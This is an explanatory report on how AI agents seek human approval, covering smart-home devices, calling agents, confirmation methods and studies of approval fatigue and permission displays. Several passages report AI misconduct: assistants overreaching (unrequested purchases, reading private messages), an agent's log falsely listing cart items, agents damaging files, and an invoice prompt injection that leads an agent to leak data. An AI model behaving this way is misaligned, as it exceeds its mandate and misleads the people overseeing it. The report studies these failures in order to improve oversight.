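Five seconds is long enough to step out from under a door, but perhaps not to reach a button on the far wall. A small child may not understand the alarm. The countdown therefore can't be the only protection, and other parts of the federal standard don't depend on anyone reacting. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) requires an opener to be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds. It must also reopen a door that hasn't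 closed completely within 30 seconds. Most openers also have an electric eye that detects people under the door.

Someone also has to enable unattended closing deliberately, for example by setting a switch on the opener. Installing and setting up an add-on device can count as the deliberate act. This consent is given only once, possibly by a previous owner, so the current owners may never have agreed to a door that moves on its own. That makes the warning label Matias describes, which goes near the wall controls, more useful than it looks. The rule bans unattended closing for some older designs, namely one-piece and swinging doors.

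The Commission added requirements for internet-connected accessories in 2018. If an accessory has a separate alarm or light, it must check that both are connected and working before it moves the door.

These requirements apply to the equipment, so they work whether the command comes from a person, a timer or an AI agent that has misread its instructions. The weak point is equipment that doesn't comply. Matias warns that not all third-party devices are certified, and that nobody should add one to an old opener that lacks an electric eye.

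The alarm is meant to prevent injuries, so it does little to prevent burglary. The rule requires the alarm before the door closes, but before it opens only if an accessory can't tell which way the door will move. Google's PIN reduces the risk of opening the door to an intruder. A garage connected to Google Assistant needs both the alarm and the PIN.

### Starting ovens and heaters

The garage rule, which gives people five seconds to get out of the way, doesn't extend to ovens or heaters, where the main danger is fire. The useful check for an oven is whether someone has recently looked inside and around it, which neither a PIN nor a fingerprint can establish.

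Some manufacturers put a remote-start button on the oven itself. A person has to press it before an app can turn on the heat, and opening the door may cancel the permission. The person pressing the button is standing at the oven and has a chance to notice a plastic tray left inside. Unlike the switch on a garage door opener, the button has to be pressed again for later uses, so the permission doesn't carry over after circumstances have changed.

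Google has been more cautious about controlling ovens through automations than by voice command. In January 2026 it let automations start and stop appliances such as washers and coffee machines, but not smart ovens. In March it announced that people could tell Gemini for Home to "Preheat the smart oven to 350°". That month it also let automations react to an oven that was already running, for example by sending a reminder. A spoken command at least means that somebody wants the oven on now, though they may not be in the kitchen.

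The closest thing to an appliance rule in Google's list is the compulsory yes-or-no confirmation for air conditioners in Japan. Japan has restricted remote operation of household appliances for safety reasons, which may explain the requirement. Elsewhere, a manufacturer can connect a heater without requiring any confirmation.

Smart plugs bypass even the checks that manufacturers have chosen to add. If someone leaves an ordinary space heater switched on and connects it to a smart plug, the command "turn on the plug" starts the heater. The heater has no remote-start button to press first, and the assistant has no information about what the plug is powering unless the owner has provided it. Until plugs can detect what they are powering, the safest rule for a household is not to plug heaters into them.

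## How are phone calls by and to AI agents confirmed or delayed?

Asking for approval during a phone call is awkward because someone is waiting on the line, so Google's Gemini gets most of its approvals before it dials. An AI agent that answers a company's phone has to confirm details aloud as the caller gives them. A watch that detects a bad fall may call an ambulance without approval.

### What the user approves before Gemini dials

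In September 2026 Google launched Call for Me, which lets Gemini phone businesses from a Pixel 11. Blake (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* that Gemini first shows a summary of the task, the number it will call and the information it will share. It dials only after the user taps "Call for me". The list of information is worth checking because the user can't take back what Gemini has already told a business.

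In November Google added calls to Gemini Tasks, the part of the Gemini app that runs errands. The calls work only in the US and are unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, according to Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026). GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that the user approves a brief setting out what the agent may agree to, which can include alternatives such as a table at 7:30 if 7:00 is full. If the restaurant asks for something outside the brief, Gemini is supposed to end the call and report back.

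A brief resembles the limits a buyer can sign under AP2, but it is written in ordinary sentences. A payment company's software can check whether $123 exceeds a $120 limit, but during a call a language model has to decide whether "a quiet table" includes the one beside the kitchen. Most limits in a brief are therefore probably instructed stops.

Deposits are simpler, because Gemini can't give a card number or pay by phone. It also can't share passwords or health information. But the user can still owe money after a call. Oberoi (2026), in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*, gives the example of asking Gemini to add a second pizza to an order. Someone will have to pay for that pizza when it arrives. A restaurant might also charge $25 per person for not showing up, so a careful user would specify whether the agent may accept such a fee.

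Ending the call protects the user from a bad deal but may lose the table. Call for Me also lets users follow a live transcript, listen in or tap "Take over", in which case Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call. This is management-by-exception, and it works only if the user is paying attention when the restaurant makes its offer. Someone who listens to the whole call saves little effort, although Gemini still handles the wait on hold.

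An agent that calls several businesses at once also risks double-booking. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) retells an example from Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, who asked Gemini to book a car service at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini called both at once, booked a time and put it in the calendar in under five minutes. If both dealerships had offered a slot at the same moment, Gemini would have needed a rule to stop it from accepting both.

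Some calls only collect information. After the user answers a short list of questions, Google Search can call nearby shops to ask whether a product is in stock (Google, 2025). When Google introduced calls about local services that year, users had to confirm that it could call businesses and share the details they had entered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI*. These calls don't commit the user to anything, so a single approval at the start is probably enough.

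### How does the user find out what the agent agreed to?

After a Call for Me call, the user gets a notification with a summary, and the Phone app keeps the transcript and recording. Gemini Tasks also provides a summary and transcript. GeekRadar recommends checking what the restaurant agreed to, since it may have offered only a place on the waiting list. The recording is better evidence of the agreed time than the summary, because if the model mistakes "7:15" for "7:50", the same error will probably appear in both the summary and the calendar.

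To cancel, the user has to contact the restaurant or ask Gemini to call again, and the restaurant's policy determines whether there is a fee. The time to cancel for free may therefore be running out before the user has read the notification. Gemini could reduce this risk by asking for the cancellation deadline during the call and putting it at the top of the summary.

*Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, also calls US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month. Meta tested having human contractors "quietly handle" some of the early calls, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026). Someone who was happy to give a phone number and medical appointment details to software might not have wanted a human contractor to have them. An approval bound to the exact action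 would have named the contractor as another recipient of those details.

Meta tried the contractors after businesses began hanging up on Muse, then dropped them because of privacy concerns and problems with some call center operators, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). When Google's Gemini calls a business, it identifies itself as an AI and discloses that it is recording. Businesses can opt out of these calls. Google also limits repeated calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night.

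Schenck (2026) reports in *Forget booking restaurant reservations* that Google may extend the feature to friends and family. Gemini could then pass on news, or ask a relative a question and report the answer. Conversations with relatives are less predictable than restaurant bookings, so it would be harder to list beforehand everything the agent may reveal.

### "Did you say two?"

When a person phones an AI agent to buy theater tickets, the agent may mishear them, and the caller has no screen showing what the agent heard. Designers of phone systems have three main ways to check that the agent heard correctly.

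| Method | What the agent says | What the caller must do if it misheard |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Did you say two?" | Say no and repeat the number |
| Implicit confirmation | "Two tickets, for which day?" | Correct the number instead of just answering the question |
| Read-back | "Two tickets for Friday at eight, $48 in total. Shall I book them?" | Notice the wrong detail among the right ones |

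An explicit confirmation waits for the caller to say yes. An implicit confirmation includes the detail in the next question, such as "What day would you like the two tickets for?", and a caller who answers "Friday" without correcting the number has accepted two tickets. Implicit confirmation is therefore closer to a countdown, which proceeds unless someone objects, than to an approval request, which waits for an answer.

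Implicit confirmation is faster than explicit confirmation. Danieli and Gerbino (1995) compared the two in an Italian train timetable service in *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*. The explicit version completed more requests and needed fewer repairs, but its conversations took about twice as long.

Callers also leave some mistakes uncorrected. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (2005), Bohus and Rudnicky studied people using a phone system that booked conference rooms. When the system implicitly confirmed something wrong, people corrected it only about half the time. Most of the errors they ignored didn't affect the booking, but a company still can't assume that callers have checked a detail just because they didn't correct it.

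Small error rates add up over an order. If an agent hears each of five details correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If callers catch half the mistakes, about 12% of orders still contain one, and if they catch 90%, about 2.5% do. The accuracy and catch rates are assumptions, and current speech recognition may do better than 95% on a quiet line.

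When mishearing is rare, explicit confirmation may not be worth the time. In *Reducing Working Memory Load in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wolters et al., 2009), 48 people booked appointments using nine versions of a phone system. They booked faster without explicit confirmations, and just as successfully. But a hidden human operator did the listening, so there were few recognition errors for the confirmations to catch.

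The best evidence for read-back comes from conversations between people. Hospital laboratories phone urgent test results to doctors and nurses, who then repeat them back. *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) reports errors in 29 of 822 such calls (3.5%), which the read-back allowed staff to correct. These were short messages between professionals who knew what a plausible result looked like, so a customer ordering dinner for six in a noisy room may catch fewer errors.

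A sensible agent would therefore mix the methods. It could confirm the number of tickets implicitly, ask explicitly when the line is noisy or the number is unusual, and read back the order once before charging the card.

Card numbers need a different check, which software can do without reading the number aloud. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so the software can detect any single wrong digit. Many companies have callers type the number on the keypad instead of saying it, which also keeps anyone in the room from hearing it.

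### Voice agents at the drive-through

Restaurants have tested voice agents on a large scale, with mixed results. McDonald's ended a trial with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024, after customers posted videos of orders going wrong. Presto Automation, which supplied voice agents to other chains, disclosed in 2023 that human workers helped with more than 70% of orders. With that much human help, a chain could report few wrong orders even if its AI made many mistakes.

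The Wall Street Journal reported that by August 2025 Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs and was reconsidering where to use it. One customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water. Reading the order back wouldn't have helped, because the customer would presumably have confirmed it. A limit on quantity would have caught it, as would sending any order over a certain size to an employee.

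These cases show how voice agents fail, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people rarely post videos of correct orders. To compare confirmation methods, a restaurant chain would have to assign them at random and record wrong orders and the time each car spends at the drive-through.

### When should a confirmation move to a screen?

People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it silently at around 240. More importantly, someone reading a confirmation can skip to the total, go back to the address or compare two lines. A listener has to hear everything in order, and asking the agent to repeat one item may mean hearing the whole list again.

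Memory also limits spoken confirmation, because people can typically hold only about four separate items in mind at once. When an agent reads back a 20-item grocery order, the caller has to compare each item with what they meant to buy while listening to the next. At three seconds an item, this takes a minute, and by the end the caller has probably forgotten whether the milk was whole or skimmed. They may say yes just to end the call, so their yes is weak evidence that the order is correct.

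Shorter groups help. The agent could confirm the dairy products, then the vegetables, and finish with the total and the delivery time. But for many orders it would be better to send a text message or show the order in an app, especially when it involves:

- more than about four details
- an email address, street address or booking code, where one wrong character matters
- terms that the caller may need later, such as a cancellation deadline
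- a large payment, or one to somebody new

Sending the message to a number already on the caller's account also gives weak evidence of who is calling. The company could hold a large order until the caller taps to confirm. For a table at a busy restaurant, it makes more sense to book at once and then send the details with a link to cancel.

Callers can't always use a screen, since they may be driving, blind or on a landline. The agent then has to keep the spoken version short and repeat any part of it on request. A driver could also get the text after parking, if the booking can still be changed then.

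### Calling an ambulance unless someone objects

Gemini's calling features can't phone emergency services. Phones and watches make those calls with separate software that detects a likely crash or fall, sounds an alarm and starts a countdown.

| Device feature | What happens before the call |
|---|---|
| Apple Crash Detection | An alert appears, and the device calls after 20 seconds unless the user cancels |
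| Apple Watch fall detection | If the user stays still for about a minute, a 30-second countdown begins |
| Google Pixel Watch fall detection | If the user stays still for around 30 seconds, an alarm sounds, and the watch calls after about another minute |

Per-action consent would fail here because the people who most need help may be unconscious and unable to tap "Call". The system therefore has to treat a lack of response as consent.

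Silence is also evidence that someone may need help. In an invented example, devices raise 1,000 alarms, of which 10 involve people too badly hurt to respond and 990 are false. If 95% of the people with false alarms cancel in time, about 50 don't. The devices then make around 60 calls, and one in six is for someone who needs an ambulance, compared with one in a hundred of the original alarms. If the devices called only after someone confirmed, they would avoid the 50 false calls but miss all 10 emergencies. The result depends heavily on how many people notice the alarm. If only 60% cancel in time, there are nearly 400 false calls for the same 10 emergencies.

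Something like this seems to have happened on ski slopes after Apple introduced Crash Detection on the iPhone 14 in 2022. A hard fall or sudden stop could look like a car crash, and skiers with phones under winter clothing didn't feel or hear the warning. The fire department for the Kita-Alps area of Nagano, Japan, received 919 emergency calls between December 16, 2022, and January 23, 2023. Of these, 134 were false, mostly from skiers' iPhones, The Yomiuri Shimbun reported. In Summit County, Colorado, dispatchers received 71 automated crash calls from the county's four ski areas in one January weekend.

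After a false call, dispatchers may have to call back, and if the skier still doesn't notice the phone, ski patrol may have to look for them. In a small dispatch center, this can delay help for someone else.

Apple released software updates in November 2022 and February 2023 that listed "optimizations" to Crash Detection on the iPhone 14, without explaining what had changed. Those two counts come from the feature's first winter, so they aren't a fair guide to how current phones behave. A useful follow-up would compare false calls per skier before and after the updates, and count any real crashes the newer software missed.

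A longer countdown would also reduce false calls. Going from 20 seconds to 60 would delay help in every real emergency by 40 seconds, which is a small delay if an ambulance takes ten minutes to arrive but could matter to someone who is bleeding heavily. The extra time also wouldn't help a skier who never feels the phone. Fall detection has a better way to filter out false calls, because a person who gets up and walks away within the first minute is probably fine and doesn't have to press anything to show it.

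The call has to work for a dispatcher who can't see the details on a screen. If the user doesn't respond, Apple's devices play a recorded message that gives the location as coordinates, then repeat it more quietly so that anyone nearby can talk over it. Repeating the message gives the dispatcher another chance to write the coordinates down.

Someone who notices the alarm too late can still prevent an unnecessary response. Apple tells users to stay on the line and explain that they don't need help. Hanging up is a mistake because a call that suddenly goes quiet sounds much like a real emergency to a dispatcher.

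## Do people check what they approve?

Shopping assistants, smart locks and phone agents all depend at some point on a person reading a request and refusing it if something is wrong. People do this less reliably than the designers assume. In the experiment closest to everyday use, participants approved at least 40% of the requests that went beyond what they had asked for, and those who had set their own rules beforehand approved the most.

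### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan ran the experiment online in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who worked outside the software industry. Everyone supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day, from email and calendar tasks to a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

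Each participant used one of three systems:

- The assistant asked about all 18 actions.
- An AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead and sent the other ten to the participant.
- The participant first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four things: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside the rules and ran automatically.

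| | Asked about everything | Asked when the model flagged an action | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on requests and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants with their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every request (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap between them and the model-assisted group was about 14 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

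The middle column is in some ways the most worrying, because participants approved 46.1% of the overreach actions even though the model flagged all seven in the script. Yan had also told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so every request came with a mild warning.

If the software had blocked whatever the model flagged, no overreach would have gone through. But it would also have blocked three actions that the user needed, including the ride to the airport. That is a good reason to ask a person, who can approve the actions the user needs. Asking only helps if that person can tell a needed action, like the ride, from an overreach, like the lounge pass.

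### Why did people's own rules protect them less?

Participants mostly set rules that left each request for them to decide. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories, so they answered requests much as they would have without any rules.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the remaining 199 and approved 133. So they had said yes, when asked, to about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

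"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. The rule for sending and publishing covered both an RSVP to a dinner host and a public post about being away, so "never" would have blocked both. For private information, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although "never" wouldn't have blocked anything the assistant had a legitimate reason to read that day. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

Some people also hesitated to turn a firm opinion into a rule. Before the task, participants answered two questions per category about what an assistant should do, such as whether it should buy an optional add-on without being told to. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "allow" to both questions or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

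It is harder to explain why this group approved a much larger share of the requests it saw. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see requests they might well have refused. But even counting the overreach actions that the rules blocked, 60% went ahead in this group, against 40% among people who answered every request. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't collect reasons.

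The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11. They didn't reliably save time over the short session, because setting them took about half a minute. Over weeks of use, the saving would presumably grow.

### Did people overlook the extras or want them?

Approval varied a lot between the seven overreach actions.

| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Asked when the model flagged it | Asked under an "ask" rule |
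|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

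Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which may have been reasonable, since the call was free and many travelers would welcome it. Yan counted it as overreach because the user hadn't asked for a call, a fair but strict definition. Excluding the call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the pattern remains.

Price doesn't seem to have mattered much. The insurance cost half as much as the lounge pass, but of the 34 people who answered every request, 12 approved the insurance and 11 approved the pass. Every group approved the public post least often, possibly because it is easy to picture a burglar reading it.

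Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because the study measured whether an action was within the task, and people can reasonably welcome things they didn't ask for, such as a lounge pass. But participants' earlier answers suggest that this doesn't explain every approval. People in the rules group received 56 requests for kinds of overreach they had earlier said an assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, since $12 for insurance sounds more sensible than "an optional add-on". That explanation seems less likely when the request was to read their private messages.

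Each request described a single action in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so unreadable requests can't be the explanation. People who answered every request spent about eight seconds on each, which is long enough to read a sentence. They probably read most requests and judged whether the action sounded reasonable, without comparing it with what they had asked the assistant to do. Overreach by a helpful assistant usually sounds reasonable, so this check won't stop much of it.

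### Eleven minutes and no real money

The participants had nothing at stake, since the bank account, the messages and the flight were all invented. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes and paid $10. People might check a charge to their own card more carefully. On the other hand, more than a third of the proposed actions were overreach, and a decent assistant would overreach much less often. Someone who has approved 200 sensible grocery orders is probably less alert to the next one than a participant who has just seen three strange requests in a row.

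Assignment was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, but the rules group ended up small, so all later recruits went into it. Excluding them leaves 16 people in that group and widens the gap between it and the people who answered every request from 20 points to 25. The late recruits therefore didn't create the result, but 16 people is a small sample.

The three systems differed in several ways, including how many requests people saw and when they decided, so the study can't show that writing rules causes people to approve more. Yan is also the only author, and a replication by another team, preferably with real purchases, would be valuable. The exact percentages probably won't apply to a real shopping assistant. The more durable finding is that people approved a good deal of overreach under all three systems, even when the requests were short and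 clear.

### Can a careful person approve 97% of requests?

Most evidence from actual use comes from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both pages link the high rate to approval fatigue.

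A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most of the requests may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are bad. A careful user refuses only the 30 bad ones. A careless user refuses 30 at random, of which about one is bad. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user approves about 29 bad ones.

The careful user and the careless one differ in their unsafe approval rate, the share of bad requests that a person approves. The rate is 0% for the careful user and about 97% for the careless one. Companies can't easily calculate it from their ordinary records because nobody has marked which requests should have been refused.

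Anthropic tried to measure directly whether people check what they approve. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers refused, and 86% approved it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

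This result is much worse than any in Yan's study. The dangerous command was a single line of technical text among many routine ones, whereas Yan's participants saw several odd requests in plain English. The testers also had little reason to protect the test environment, since it didn't contain their own projects. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automatic reviewer, so it benefits if people seem bad at checking what they approve. Still, the true figure could be well below 86% and remain worrying.

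Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The same users are much pickier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to object to than a command, and a rejection may only mean that the user has thought of something better. But the rate is evidence against the idea that people will click "yes" on anything. They seem to pay more attention when asked about the work they care about.

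### Do people become less careful with practice?

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who rushed may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start, before fatigue had much time to set in. An assistant that asked less often might keep the share they caught from falling from 17% to 5%, but people would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

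*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined a slower version of the same process. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

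Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation: people respond less to something the more often they see it. But the agents also received updates during those months, and reviewers would approve better code more often and comment on it less. Without a separate measure of code quality, the data can't show whether habituation or better code caused the change. The reviewers were also far from rubber-stamping, since they approved only 42% of the changes even in their last tenth of reviews.

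Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about approval requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner said in an interview, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

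These are self-reports, so they may understate how often people approve requests without reading them. People may still be right about which requests they check more carefully. Around 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, provided the request makes clear which kind it is.

Handing work to a machine can wear away people's skill as well as their attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with AI agents. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from professional work. The effect would be milder for shopping, but someone who hasn't compared prices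 for a year may not notice that $9 is a lot for a carton of eggs.

### Browser warnings and app permissions

People were ignoring security messages long before AI agents began asking for approval. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Akhawe and Felt then studied browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked through about 70% of the warnings that a site's secure connection might not be trustworthy, while Firefox users clicked through only about a third. This gap suggests that people don't inevitably ignore warnings, though the browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so design doesn't explain all of it.

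Agent requests could be easier or harder to check than browser warnings. A browser shows nearly the same warning each time, so people learn to recognize and dismiss it. Agent requests vary, so an unusual one might stand out. But most of them look like ordinary steps in an errand the user wanted done, whereas a browser warning indicates that something may be wrong. Refusing a request can also leave the errand unfinished.

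Approving an agent's action also takes more judgment than responding to a browser warning, where the user decides whether a site is safe. The agent's user has to judge both what the action will do and whether it fits the original request. Yan's participants seem to have skipped the second check, which also takes some memory, particularly if the user gave the instruction yesterday and the approval prompt arrives during dinner.

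### When people switch the requests off

Some people avoid being asked for approval at all. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. The habit seems to grow with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run about 20% of sessions entirely without asking for permission, and experienced users give it more freedom.

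*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files or being open to attacks that could make them do so. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

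User approval was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on a setting that lets everything through. In 31, the agent asked but the request didn't tell the user enough to decide. Some reports involved both. In this collection, then, users more often had no request to read than missed the danger in a clear one.

The uninformative requests are a different problem from the one in Yan's study. A user might see a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a common way to install software. Its effect depends on the contents of that file, which the request doesn't show, so reading the line slowly wouldn't help. Better displays might, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an 80-person test of several such displays.

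The 290 reports can't show how well approval works overall, because people post when an agent wipes their drive but rarely when they refuse a bad command. There is also no count of people who used these agents without trouble. Zhong and colleagues labeled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the causes, and then checked its work, so the categories are probably sound, but the exact counts could be slightly off.

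The model also appeared as a cause in 168 reports and the surrounding software in 218, both more often than the user. That seems a fair division of blame. A user who turns off hundreds of requests a day is taking a risk, but the product made them choose between that and getting little done.

### Why does it still feel like control?

Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three systems. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably between the group with its own rules and the other two, even though that group let the most overreach through. A company that tested these systems by asking customers how they felt would probably conclude that all three worked well.

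Other studies have found the same mismatch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed these defects but felt highly confident. Many had checked the code, but their checks were too general to have revealed the problem.

Experienced users knowingly skip some checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large company, and found that they aimed for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat code as correct if it passed its tests. A shopper who approves a basket after checking only that the total seems about right is doing something similar, and would catch a $900 grocery order but miss the wrong kind of milk.

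People also tend to check an agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart. A participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two. Most attempts at the pizza task succeeded, but participants and the agent reached a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

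A visible failure did make people look again. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily spotted faulty code when they saw a check fail. An unwanted purchase rarely gives such a signal, because the payment goes through and the lounge pass arrives with a normal receipt.

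## Do clearer requests and forced waits make people check more carefully?

People in Yan's study could read every request, but they still approved many actions that went beyond their instructions, apparently because they didn't compare the two. Showing each action beside the user's instructions should make this comparison easier. In the best recent test, the most helpful display reduced unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the barest one. Forced waits have worked less well. They stop some people from approving bad requests, but they also discourage people from approving good ones.

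### Four displays for the same actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review the actions of an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the actions would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start.

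- The bare request gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed request added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in time order.
- The linked display contained the same facts as the log, but quoted the user's restriction at the top, showed the exact action below it, and summed up the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps. Reviewers could open the records behind that summary.

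| | Bare request | Detailed request | Full log | Linked display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers about what was happening | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reviewers approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the bare display and 39 with the full log. They approved 29 with the linked display, which rearranged the same facts as the log, but this further drop may have been due to chance. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the rearrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers took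 about five seconds less per decision with the linked display than with the log.

The study can't show which part of the log helped, because participants saw the user's restriction and the list of past steps together. This matters because quoting the restriction is much easier than recording everything an agent does. A shopping assistant could already print "You said: no nuts" above the basket. That line addresses the comparison that Yan's participants seem to have skipped, and testing it by itself would take little effort.

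Better displays also slow people down and lead them to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. At the rates in the table, people with the linked display would approve about three fewer unsafe requests than people with the bare one, but they would refuse about 58 more harmless ones. At 17 extra seconds per request, they would also spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers, but it clearly isn't for groceries.

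Rates in real use would probably differ. The volunteers were unpaid, each display had only 20 users, and half of the requests were unsafe, which would make people suspicious. People who rarely see a bad request would presumably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it beforehand.

### The invoice that passes every check

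Reading carefully isn't always enough, and one of the study's examples shows why. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The bare request mentions a report and an auditor, both of which the user expects. The exact details also look right, because the file name is unremarkable and the auditor is an approved recipient. A careful person could therefore approve either version. Binding the approval to this file and recipient doesn't help, because it would still authorize the leak the user wanted to prevent. So some of the 55% unsafe approvals with the bare request were probably not due to carelessness.

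The full log contains both the restriction and a record that the agent selected raw rows, but the reviewer has to notice that record among the other entries and connect it to the attachment. The linked display makes this connection with the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The display doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with "summary totals only".

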